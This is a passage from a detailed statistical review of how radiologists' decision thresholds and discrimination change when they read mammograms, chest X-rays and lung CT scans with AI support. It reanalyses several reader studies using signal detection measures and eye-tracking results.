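| Asymmetry | 166 | 34 (20%) | 4 |
| Architectural distortion | 202 | 46 (23%) | 10 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that wrong changes were more common for subtle signs, such as asymmetry and architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern), than for calcifications. The counts support this only for all changes, right and wrong together. The radiologists rarely withdrew a positive read for calcifications, but when they did, they were usually wrong. They did so more than twice as often for asymmetries and were nearly always right. As a share of all positive reads, wrong changes were about as common for calcifications (6%) as for distortions (5%), and rarer for asymmetries (2%). A rate per cancer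 would be more informative, but it would require the number of cancers with each sign.

### One-sided agreement with the AI

The study doesn't sort the reads by what the AI showed, so its results can't directly separate an overall shift in the radiologists' thresholds from one that depended on the AI's output, but its totals narrow the possibilities. The radiologists without AI flagged 126 healthy women before the consensus discussion. The AI flagged only 15, so it must have cleared at least 111 of those 126. When a radiologist and the AI disagreed about a healthy woman, the radiologist was nearly always the one who found the mammogram suspicious.

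Suppose the radiologists, treated as one reader, raised their threshold by 0.65 for every examination the AI cleared and left it unchanged for every examination the AI flagged. If their errors were independent of the AI's, their sensitivity would have been 74% and their specificity 86%, almost exactly as observed. If they had also lowered the threshold by 0.65 for flagged examinations, their sensitivity would have risen to 83%. A one-sided shift, in which the radiologists responded strongly to the AI's all-clear and little to its flags, therefore fits the results well. Such a shift would also raise pooled d′ by itself, as in the first worked example. The 0.65 is only a rough figure because the radiologists' errors surely overlap with the AI's.

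The radiologists sometimes overruled the AI, however. Of the women with cancer, they recalled 284 and the AI flagged 261, so they recalled at least 23 whom the AI had cleared.

### Why the radiologists started out so liberal

Even without AI, the study radiologists had a very different threshold from those who had read the same mammograms in routine screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute this to the prevalence effect, in which people report targets more readily when targets are common and miss more of them when they are rare, as in the experiment that Kunar cites. Nobody told the Karolinska radiologists that half the women had cancer, but they could have noticed how often something suspicious appeared. Moving the threshold in response is reasonable, because an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be cancer in such a set than in a screening clinic.

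The effect is mainly a change in c. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search for rare targets with one in which about half the images had a target. People were much more conservative when targets were rare, with a shift of 1.8 standard deviations of the c values, but d′ showed no reliable difference. This may overestimate the shift for radiologists at work, because small studies reported the largest shifts, possibly due to publication bias, and the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which clinicians seldom do.

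Radiologists show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American hospital over nine months, keeping prevalence near 1%. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers and called 20% of the healthy cases positive. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed 12% of the cancers and called 27% of the healthy cases positive. These rates give a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, though with so few cases the difference in d′ could be chance. The comparison can't isolate prevalence, since the six knew that no patient depended on their laboratory answers. Evans and colleagues argue that real patients should have made the radiologists more careful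 in the clinic.

At Karolinska, c was 1.15 lower in the study than in the original screening, but d′ was also 1.1 lower, which the prevalence effect doesn't predict. The comparison itself creates part of the gap. Follow-up tests could find cancer in the women the original radiologists recalled, but a cancer they missed counted only if it came to light within two years. The study radiologists also lacked earlier mammograms, biopsy histories and reports of symptoms. An unusual patch of tissue is less worrying if it looked the same two years ago. The consensus discussion cleared 11 of the 17 healthy women whom a reader had flagged in the original screening, compared with two of 126 in the study without AI.

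Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023), in *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists’ observer performance?*, reviewed 15 studies on the effect of earlier images. Average specificity was 87.5% with earlier images and 80.5% without them, while average sensitivity was 73.3% with them and 75.8% without. If we treat these averages as single operating points, removing earlier images lowers d′ and c by about 0.2 each. That is a small part of the difference at Karolinska, although the averages mix very different studies. Artificial conditions may also contribute to that difference. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists in a laboratory recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases when free to choose, compared with a clinical target of 10%. The study suggests that they may have expected more cancers than usual and known that no real woman would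 be recalled.

None of this differed between the Karolinska sessions with and without AI. If the radiologists had still been learning how common cancer was, they should have become more liberal in the second session, but they became stricter. However, the AI flagged 36% of the examinations, while they had flagged 59%, and this may have led them to think cancer was rarer than they had assumed.

The study's unusual starting point matters most when applying its result. AI helped the study's radiologists avoid 71 false recalls, but the radiologists who originally read the mammograms had recalled only six of the same 379 healthy women, so AI could have prevented at most six false recalls there. Radiologists' thresholds could also shift in a similar way if a clinic used AI to sort mammograms into high-risk and low-risk lists with different cancer prevalence.

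### The pull towards the AI's operating point

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, radiologists shift towards the AI's operating point, so misses and false alarms change in opposite directions. In the second, radiologists rely too much on wrong suggestions and make more errors of every kind. Their results look like the first kind, because misses rose from 72 to 95 while false recalls fell from 124 to 53. On the z scale, both rates moved about halfway from the radiologists' unaided values to the AI's.

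They think that screening programmes could benefit from such a pull. If one AI drew strict and lenient radiologists towards the same operating point, a woman's chance of recall would depend less on which radiologist read her mammogram. A programme could also choose the AI's threshold so that readers find more cancers in high-risk groups and recall fewer healthy women in low-risk groups.

A screening programme that wanted to use the AI's pull on readers' thresholds would need to know what those thresholds were before the AI was introduced. The AI's c of 0.63 was more conservative than the study radiologists' −0.22 but more liberal than the original radiologists' 0.93, so the same AI might have made the original radiologists recall more women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues say these effects may be impossible to estimate in advance, and recommend monitoring radiologists after an AI is introduced.

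It is also uncertain how generally an AI's threshold shifts its readers' thresholds. The most direct test is to give readers the same AI at two different thresholds. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) did this with six radiologists and 375 chest X-rays. For nodules and other lung opacities, the AI alone had a specificity of 39.0% at the sensitive setting and 54.7% at the specific setting. The radiologists' specificity was 52.3% with the sensitive setting and 57.3% with the specific setting, a clear difference in the expected direction. Their sensitivity was nearly the same with both.

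But most of that difference existed before the radiologists saw the AI's output. They read every image without AI at the start of each session, and their specificity was then 54.8% in the session with the sensitive setting and 59.1% in the other. Seeing the AI's output lowered c by nearly the same amount in both, 0.13 with the sensitive setting and 0.11 with the specific one. The radiologists worked through the images over several sittings, so an AI that flagged a lot might have made them more liberal even when they read without it, but chance explains the difference equally well.

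*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* found that AI help moved radiologists' threshold away from the AI's own, which contradicts the idea of a simple pull toward it. Three radiologists checked children's abdominal X-rays for a bowel blockage in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 81.7%, so its c was zero. With its help, the radiologists' specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%, well above the AI's, while their sensitivity stayed near 50%. Their c rose from about 0.37 to 0.77. Most of the change came from one radiologist, who had started with a specificity of only 55%.

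Readers can also miss more cancers and raise more false alarms without any increase in trust. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in Strasbourg made the final decision on mammograms after seeing the marks of a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. Their sensitivity was 85.2% and their specificity 79.5% after an AI, compared with 90.7% and 83.6% after a human. Their d′ was therefore about 0.4 lower after the AI, while c was nearly the same.

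The radiologists made more errors with the AI because it gave them more errors to correct, not because they relied on it too much. Its specificity as a first reader was 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the humans. The radiologists were more critical of the AI than of their colleagues. When Sossavi and colleagues accounted for whether the first read was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI read as after a human one. The radiologists also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew whether it was an AI or a human, 19.1% compared with 13.6%.

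## Mammogram readers and the cancers AI missed

Two studies from 2026 examined how readers treated cancers that AI missed, which the Karolinska results can't show. Both used mammograms that commercial AI had actually misread, whereas invented or altered AI results may put errors on images that the software would read correctly.

### Fewer recalls on both kinds of AI error

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme to read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the set first without AI, then six weeks later with software from Lunit, which marks any region it scores at 10 or more out of 100. Forty of the women had cancer, and the AI found 26 of these cancers and missed 14. It also wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

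On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (10 cancers caught) to 39% with it (five or six caught). On the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% (three women cleared) to 39% (five or six cleared).

Both changes are conservative, because the readers recalled fewer women in both groups. Simply following the AI would not produce this pattern. If the readers had copied the AI on 45% of the cases, their sensitivity on the missed cancers would have fallen from 71% to 39%, as it did. But their specificity on the wrongly flagged women would have fallen from 21% to about 12% instead of rising.

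On the z scale, recall rates fell by 0.83 for the cancers AI missed and by 0.53 for the women it wrongly flagged. If only thresholds changed, readers' threshold for recall rose by an average of 0.68, and the AI's output moved it only 0.15 above or below that average, higher for the missed cancers and lower for the wrongly flagged women.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) concludes that the readers handled the AI's false alarms well and maintained good specificity. But their specificity was 39%, which means they still recalled 61% of these healthy women. They had recalled 79% without AI, so the images must have looked suspicious to people as well as to the software.

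### Low scores as reassurance

A Lunit mark can have a score as low as 10, which indicates little suspicion of cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of the healthy examinations, on which the AI had placed a mark scored 35 on each of the two views of the left breast and a mark scored 10 on the right breast. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, who used software from the same company, counted only scores of 40 or more as flags, so they would have classed this examination as cleared. A reader worried about something in the left breast may have taken the 35 to mean it was probably harmless.

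An earlier Dutch study suggests that readers do respond to the size of the score. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists read them first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with a system called Transpara. Transpara sorts examinations into four risk categories by the highest score of any region, and the radiologists saw the category as soon as they opened an examination. Gommers's thesis gives the recall decisions for each category, and the last column here shows them converted to z.

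| AI category (score) | Cancers recalled, without and with AI | Healthy women recalled, without and with AI | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 40) | No cancers | 6.2%, 1.8% | −0.57 |
| Intermediate (40–59) | 46%, 40% | 13.2%, 14.2% | −0.16 (cancers), +0.05 (healthy) |
| Medium-high (60–79) | 55%, 62% | 54%, 60% | +0.18 (cancers), +0.16 (healthy) |
| Very high (80 or more) | 89.5%, 95.6% | No healthy women | +0.45 |

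The radiologists needed more evidence to recall a woman when the AI score was low and less when it was high, while intermediate scores hardly changed their threshold. But an intermediate score could still lead them to miss a cancer. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled a 50-year-old woman with an ill-defined mass when they read alone, but only four did after the AI put her in the intermediate category. Gommers suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores reassured the radiologists and high scores made them take a second look.

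The two middle rows are based on few examinations. The intermediate category had four cancers and 24 healthy women, and the medium-high category had 12 cancers and four healthy women. The low and very high categories each contain only one kind of patient, so a moved threshold can't be distinguished from better discrimination there. Still, the changes in z rise steadily with the score.

If the British readers treated Lunit's scores in the same way, and many of the 14 false alarms had low scores, then the rise in specificity was an output-dependent shift after all, because readers took a weak mark as an all-clear. Sorting the 14 false alarms by score would test this. If the explanation is right, specificity should have risen for weak marks and fallen for strong ones.

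### Session order and the choice of cases

The British readers always used AI in the second session, so they may have become stricter just because they had seen the images before. The Karolinska radiologists also used AI second, after the same six-week gap, and also became stricter. But the 12 Dutch radiologists read in the same fixed order, and their c went from 0.16 to 0.11, which is slightly more liberal. So neither a second session nor having AI as a safety net always makes readers stricter. The two groups that became stricter both used Lunit's software with marks from a score of 10 upwards. This fits the idea that weak marks reassure readers, but two groups could easily share a feature by coincidence.

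Case selection is less of a problem here than in the chest X-ray experiment with the invented AI, because Taib and colleagues chose cases based on the AI's mistakes rather than on how well the readers had done in the first session.

However, the study included so many of the AI's mistakes that its flags were useless as a guide to which women had cancer. The AI flagged 65% of the women with cancer and 70% of the healthy women, so a cleared woman was slightly more likely to have cancer than a flagged one (14 of 20, compared with 26 of 40). Readers could still benefit from a mark in the right place, but adjusting their threshold in response to the AI's flags was bound to do harm on average. The fall from 71% to 39% shows what can happen when the AI misses a cancer, but not whether a clinic with a normal mix of cases would gain or lose from using AI.

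Distrust of the AI doesn't seem to explain these results, though the readers may have noticed how poor it was. Distrust could explain why they resisted its false alarms, but readers who ignored the AI should have returned to the unaided specificity of 21%, and theirs was 39%. It also wouldn't explain why their sensitivity fell.

The 32 cases that the AI judged correctly could help decide between these explanations. An overall shift should have lowered sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI found. If readers were responding to the scores, sensitivity on these cancers should have stayed the same or risen where the score was high. In their abstract, Taib and colleagues give accuracy only for the cases that the AI got wrong, so d′ and c cannot be calculated from it for flagged and cleared cases. Even the full figures would be weak evidence about cleared cases, because the AI correctly cleared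 only six women, a limitation that Taib and colleagues acknowledge.

### Nine Dutch radiologists in random order

Gommers and three colleagues removed the problem of session order in their own 2026 study, a chapter of the thesis, by randomizing the order for each reader. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, at least 18 days apart. In one session they had no AI. In another, "on request", they saw the AI's category for the examination immediately but had to click a button to see its marks. In the third, "full concurrent", they saw both immediately.

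The AI was again Transpara, in a version that marks only regions with a score of 43 or more and puts examinations without marks in the low category. Gommers and colleagues deliberately included many cancers with low scores and many healthy women with high ones. The published rates imply that the AI flagged 66 of the 75 cancers and 39 of the 75 healthy women. Unlike the AI in the British study, it was still informative. Of the women it flagged, 63% had cancer, compared with 20% of those it cleared.

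Across all 150 examinations, c was 0.00 without AI, −0.02 with marks on request and 0.04 with everything shown at once, so the threshold did not shift overall. Gommers reports results separately for cases the AI judged correctly and incorrectly. Regrouping the same rates by what the AI showed gives the following values.

| Examinations | AI support | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | None | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
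| Cleared | On request | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 1.22 |
| Cleared | Full concurrent | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Flagged | None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.08 | −0.29 |
| Flagged | On request | 0.84 | 0.43 | 1.16 | −0.41 |
| Flagged | Full concurrent | 0.81 | 0.43 | 1.05 | −0.34 |

With full concurrent AI support, readers' decision threshold (c) rose by almost half a standard deviation for examinations the AI had cleared, while their ability to distinguish examinations with cancer from those without (d′) fell slightly. Both measures barely changed for examinations the AI had flagged.

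These values are calculated from reader averages, and those for the cancers the AI cleared are uncertain because each H is based on only 81 readings of nine cancers. The radiologists recalled 22 of the 81 without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with full concurrent support. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 5% to 49% without AI and from 0% to 28% with full support. The difference between those two conditions (p = 0.03) did not meet the stricter significance threshold of 0.017 that Gommers and colleagues set because they made three comparisons. The false-positive results are more reliable because they come from 324 readings per condition, covering 36 healthy women. False positives fell from 38 without AI to 18 with either form of AI support.

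When the AI cleared an examination, both AI conditions gave the radiologist the same information, a low category, because there were no marks to show or hide. The difference between 16 and 10 recalled cancers is therefore probably chance, and we can combine the two conditions. Together they give a d′ of 0.60 and a c of 1.29, compared with 0.58 and 0.90 without AI. On these figures, the AI's all-clear raised the radiologists' threshold by about 0.4 and left their discrimination almost unchanged.

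Even without AI, c was 1.18 higher for the examinations that the AI would clear than for those it would flag, evidently because the AI flagged many of the same images that the radiologists found suspicious. With full concurrent support, the gap was 1.72, almost as wide as the 1.78 in the experiment with the invented chest X-ray AI, where the two groups of images had started out level. The AI was therefore responsible for only about a third of the gap in the mammogram study, but without the unaided readings, the whole gap would have been attributed to it.

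The response was also one-sided, much like the pattern that fitted the Karolinska totals. An all-clear made the radiologists clearly stricter, but a flag made them only about 0.1 more lenient. They had some reason to give flags little weight, because the AI flagged 105 of the 150 examinations, and such a common result gives little information about any one woman. Readers can also be too reluctant to act on a flag. In the Strasbourg study, Sossavi and colleagues found second readers dismissed a small number of the AI's correct marks.

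Counted in readings, recalls of cancers the AI had cleared fell by 12 with full concurrent support, and recalls of cancers it had flagged rose by seven. False recalls fell by 20 among women the AI had cleared and rose by 10 among women it had flagged. With marks on request, recalls of cleared cancers fell by six and recalls of flagged cancers rose by 25, while the effect on false recalls was about the same as with full support.

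These results also help explain the rise in specificity in the British study. This study randomised the order of sessions and showed no marks with a score below 43. Specificity among women the AI had wrongly flagged did not rise; it was 60% without AI and 57% with either kind of support. The British rise therefore probably came from the weak marks or the fixed order of sessions, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say which. The only effect that appeared in both studies was that readers with AI support found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed.

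The two groups also performed differently without AI. The British readers caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, and the Dutch radiologists caught 27%. Part of the difference must come from the British readers' lower threshold for recall, since they also recalled most of the wrongly flagged women. But a false all-clear can only make readers miss cancers they would otherwise have found, so the British readers had more detections to lose.

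### An AUC below one half

In Gommers, the radiologists' area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell from 0.383 without AI to 0.213 with full concurrent support on the 48 examinations that the AI got wrong. On the 102 that it got right, their AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.970. Both changes were statistically significant, unlike most of the changes in sensitivity and specificity.

The AUC of 0.213 is far worse than guessing, but it covers only the nine cancers that the AI cleared and the 39 healthy women it flagged. The radiologists were already bad at telling these groups apart without AI, because the cancers were subtle and the healthy women's images looked suspicious.

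The sorting problem also affects AUC. Radiologists who give the AI any weight will have a lower AUC on the cases it got wrong and a higher one on the cases it got right, regardless of how well they read mammograms. In the recall decisions, d′ between the cancers the AI cleared and the cancer-free examinations it flagged fell from −0.35 to −0.98, equivalent to a drop in AUC from about 0.40 to 0.25. Yet d′ changed little within the cleared examinations or within the flagged ones.

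The radiologists rated every examination from 1 to 100, so Gommers and colleagues could calculate one AUC for the examinations the AI cleared and another for those it flagged. A fall in AUC within either group would be evidence that the radiologists had become worse at telling examinations with cancer from those without.

### When to show the marks, and how many

Showing the marks at once or on request made no significant difference to AUC (0.829 and 0.830) or average reading time (35 seconds for both). Sensitivity was 72.6% with the marks shown at once and 76.1% with marks on request, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.13). All nine radiologists wanted to use AI. Seven preferred to request the marks, and three of those seven would also have liked to request the category.

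Gommers concludes that radiologists are prone to automation bias no matter when the AI's marks appear. But the experiment could hardly have shown an effect of timing on the most worrying errors, those on examinations the AI cleared. These examinations have no marks to delay, and the radiologists saw the reassuringly low category immediately in both conditions. Gommers acknowledges that delaying the category still needs testing.

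Such a delay might not help much either. In Pesapane's experiment, which AuntMinnieEurope describes, radiologists followed altered advice about as often when they saw it after their own first reading as when they saw it before. The National School of Healthcare Science lists a project that will use eye tracking to test the timing of AI results for chest X-rays.

Gommers also proposes hiding AI results when the software is uncertain, or showing them only when they conflict with the radiologist's decision. Hiding uncertain results looks promising for missed cancers if the AI tends to be uncertain about the cancers it misses, because the radiologist would then see no category instead of a falsely reassuring one. It can't help when the AI clears a cancer with high certainty.

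Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false alarms. According to AuntMinnie, they also warn against adding more marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These recommendations conflict, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the score at which a mark appears, which adds marks. Lunit's display already started at 10 out of 100, which left little room to lower it, and a mark with a score of 8 might reassure readers more than it alarms them. Vendors would need a better algorithm to miss fewer cancers without adding marks.

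An update to the AI or the mammography machine can change how well the AI performs, and radiologists used to good results may not notice. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna therefore recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases from its own population.

### Where readers look

Eye tracking can help show whether a radiologist saw a cancer the AI had missed and dismissed it, or never looked at it properly. In the 2025 study, Gommers and colleagues drew a circle around each point where a radiologist's eyes rested and measured how much of the breast the circles covered. Coverage fell from 11.1% without AI to 9.5% with it (p = 0.004), and 10 of the 12 radiologists covered less. With AI, they looked at the cancers for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but their eyes did not reach them any sooner. They did most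 of their general searching before they switched on the AI's marks, covering 7.5% of the breast before and 4.7% afterwards.

Gommers and colleagues regard this as a more efficient search, and on their images it was. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, and its lowest category contained no cancers, so the radiologists missed none by spending 20.1 seconds on these examinations instead of 25.1. But the study can't show how a shorter search affects detection when the AI wrongly places a cancer in that category, because this never happened.

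The study also sorted missed cancers by how long the radiologist had looked at them. A miss was a search error if the radiologist never looked at the cancer, a recognition error if they looked for up to one second, and a decision error if they looked for longer. Applying the published percentages to the totals gives roughly these numbers.

| Type of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | 21 | 10 |
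| Recognition error | 50 | 24 |
| Decision error | 94 | 81 |
| All misses | 165 | 115 |

AI roughly halved the misses in which the radiologist hardly looked at the cancer, but reduced those in which the radiologist looked and decided against recall by only about a seventh. This pattern fits the idea that correct marks supply evidence by showing where to look, but it is only suggestive, because the shares of the three types of miss did not differ significantly between the conditions. The table also shows that most misses happened after a long look, even without AI, so a stricter threshold could add many misses without changing where radiologists look.

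AI may widen a reader's search instead of narrowing it. In a small chest X-ray study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers shown boxes on the image found lesions sooner but took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

Taib and colleagues also tracked readers' eyes on mammograms with cancers that the AI missed. Readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and overlooked cancers as a result. But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while detections fell by almost half. At about half a second each, the fixations would also fill only a quarter of the reading time, so the measure probably leaves out much of the search. The rate also covers the whole image, so it doesn't show whether readers looked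 at the cancer.

The reports also disagree about which cases had shorter fixations with AI (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). AuntMinnie reports this result for the cancers that the AI missed. The abstract by Taib and colleagues reports it for the healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, and so does Hall, who quotes them as describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of these false marks. AuntMinnie's version is therefore probably a mistake. Shorter fixations on missed cancers would have supported the idea that readers gathered less evidence there, but for the wrongly flagged women they accompanied better decisions.

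Familiarity with the images could also have shortened the fixations, but it should affect every case, and Taib and colleagues found changes in search only where the AI was wrong. However, most of the cases the AI got right had a mark on a real cancer, and readers in the Dutch study looked at such marks for longer, which could have hidden an effect of familiarity. Image difficulty is a smaller concern. In *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) found that fixations were shortest on mammograms easy for both radiologists and AI, and longest on those difficult for both. But Taib and colleagues compared the same cases with and without AI, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

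A shorter search and a stricter threshold may also have the same cause. An all-clear from the AI gives the reader reason to think cancer is less likely, much as low prevalence does. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that prevalence has a significant effect on how people search. In the multiple decision model, low prevalence makes people stop sooner and demand more evidence. Readers who stop sooner gather less evidence, but in the statistics this can look like a shifted threshold, as at Karolinska.

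The results for the nine Dutch radiologists can't show whether they applied a stricter threshold or stopped assessing some of the examinations. If they had called 45% of the cleared examinations normal without assessing them and read the rest as usual, H would have been 0.15 and F 0.06, giving a d′ of 0.48 and a c of 1.28. The observed d′ and c for the two AI conditions together were 0.60 and 1.29. Nine cancers are too few to distinguish a d′ of 0.48 from one of 0.60.

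Gommers and colleagues recorded the radiologists' eye movements in all three conditions and plan to analyse them next. The data might show why the radiologists missed cancers that AI had cleared. If they looked at those cancers for as long as they had without AI and still let them pass, their decision threshold had moved. If they skipped them, they had not gathered the evidence.

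## Chest X-ray and lung CT readers who report more with AI

In many studies of chest X-rays and lung CT scans, readers report more findings with AI, whereas the Karolinska radiologists recalled fewer women with it. The most detailed evidence is on a system from the Australian company Harrison.ai that checks each chest X-ray for more than a hundred findings. *Effect of a comprehensive deep learning model*, the original reader study from 2021, reports an average area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.713 for radiologists without AI, 0.808 for radiologists with it and 0.957 for the AI alone. With AI, the radiologists were significantly more accurate on 102 of the 127 findings and less accurate on none.

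An AUC built from graded ratings summarises performance across every possible threshold, so it can rise even if readers over-call more patients. *What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us* reanalyses the same study with signal detection models, using 20 radiologists' readings of 1,163 cases. With AI, the radiologists discriminated better, but they lowered their threshold for reporting findings and their false-positive rates rose. The pattern appeared for individual radiologists and for individual findings.

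### The size of the shift

The published AUCs give a rough lower limit for how far the threshold moved. If the two bell curves are equally wide, d′ equals √2 × z(AUC), which makes d′ about 0.8 without AI, 1.2 with it and 2.4 for the AI alone. (An average of 127 AUCs doesn't convert exactly into an average d′.) The formulas for d′ and c also imply that

z(F) = −½d′ − c

If c stayed the same, a gain of 0.4 in d′ would lower z(F) by 0.2, and false positives would become rarer. False positives became more common, so c must have fallen by more than 0.2.

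A reader's c can fall without a rise in false positives. In *AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels*, clinicians looked for fluid around the lungs. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 89.1% and their specificity from 91.7% to 92.9%. Calculated from these rates, d′ rose from 2.13 to 2.70 and c fell from 0.32 to 0.12. The lower c makes the clinicians look more liberal, even though they made slightly fewer false alarms. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when the curves separate. A reader who finds more disease at the same false-positive rate will always have a lower c. The Harrison.ai result is more worrying because false positives rose as well.

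Readers can over-call more patients with AI without trusting it too much. The radiologists closed only about a quarter of the gap between their own d′ and the AI's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, found that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

### One model for 20 readers and 127 findings

Twenty radiologists and 127 findings make 2,540 combinations, each with one d′ and c without AI and another pair with it. Many findings are rare, so some combinations will have a sensitivity of 0 or 1, for which d′ can't be calculated. Pooling the data across readers and findings avoids this problem but loses the differences between readers and between findings.

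A hierarchical signal detection model is a compromise. In its usual form, the probability that a reader reports a finding is

P(report) = Φ(d′ × x − c)

where Φ is the reverse of z, and x is ½ if the finding is present and −½ if it is absent. Each reader and each finding can have its own d′ and c, and further terms measure how much AI changes them. The model assumes that these values vary around a common average, and it estimates the average and the variation from all the data together.

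Each estimate then lies between what the data for that finding suggest and the average for all findings. The weight on the finding's own data is

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation between findings and s is the standard error of the finding's own estimate. Suppose the average d′ is 1.6, τ is 0.4, and the cases for one finding give a d′ of 2.4. If the finding is rare and s is 0.5, w is 0.39 and the model's estimate is 1.91. If it is common and s is 0.1, w is 0.94 and the estimate is 2.35. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. It protects against flukes, but it can also hide a real exception, such as a rare finding that AI makes readers stricter about.

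Averaging across findings can hide much larger shifts in the thresholds for individual findings. In an invented example, a radiologist reads equal numbers of cases for two findings, with a d′ of 2 for both. Without AI, the radiologist is liberal about nodules and conservative about old rib fractures. With AI, the radiologist uses the same threshold for both.

| Readings | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
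| Nodules, without AI | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Rib fractures, without AI | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both pooled, without AI | 0.72 | 0.17 | 1.54 | 0.20 |
| Both pooled, with AI | 0.77 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The radiologist's threshold moved by 0.75 for each finding, but in opposite directions, so pooled c hardly changed. Pooled d′ rose by almost half a unit, although the radiologist discriminated no better than before.

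This matters for the Harrison.ai data because the reanalysis also found that "disease coverage rates" became more alike with AI. If thresholds for different findings converged, a pooled analysis would overstate the gain in discriminability. Estimating each finding separately removes that error, but pooling readers within each finding could reintroduce it if their thresholds also converged. The safest model therefore lets the estimates vary by both reader and finding.

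### Curves of unequal width

All these calculations assume that the evidence varies equally among patients with and without a finding. That is doubtful for chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung can be obvious or almost invisible. Suppose the healthy curve has its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the diseased curve has its peak at μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the threshold at t, z(F) is −t and z(H) is (μ − t) ÷ σ. Eliminating t gives

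z(H) = μ/σ + z(F)/σ

This is a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. The usual d′ is z(H) − z(F), so it stays constant along the line only if σ is 1.

Confidence ratings show whether it is, because each cut-off on the rating scale gives a separate operating point. The next table lists the four points for a reader with μ = 2 and σ = 1.5 who grades every case from 1 to 5.

| Ratings counted as positive | H | F | Apparent d′ | Apparent c |
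|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and above | 0.63 | 0.07 | 1.83 | 0.58 |
| 3 and above | 0.75 | 0.16 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 and above | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.50 | −0.25 |

All four rows come from the same readings, yet d′ seems to fall by a quarter as the threshold becomes more liberal. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a slope of 0.67, which shows that the curve for diseased cases is wider than the curve for healthy ones. Dividing μ by the root mean square of the two standard deviations gives d_a, which is 1.57 in every row.

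*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) fits a curve of this kind to mammogram readings from Radboud. These readings have finer scores than two other datasets, so they trace more of the ROC curve. Researchers can also move the threshold by changing how common the disease is. *Project 3 example human AI collaboration tester HAICT Exp7*, the plan for an experiment on people working with a simulated AI, uses this method and predicts a slope of 1.

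Unequal widths of the two evidence curves are unlikely to explain the better discriminability in the Harrison.ai study. If the curve for patients with the finding is wider, a more liberal threshold lowers measured d′, so the true gain would be larger than the measured gain. The measured gain would be too large only if the evidence varied more among patients without the finding.

### More surveillance in lung CT screening

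CT screening for lung cancer looks for nodules, small spots that are mostly harmless. The decision depends largely on nodule size, and many people with nodules return for repeat scans to check for growth. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of AI for this task. Seven compared trained radiologists with and without AI, and sensitivity was higher with AI in all seven.

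| Task | Studies | Change in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting nodules that need action | 2 | +5 to +13 | −6 to −3 |
| Detecting malignant nodules | 1 of the same 2 | +15 | −6 |
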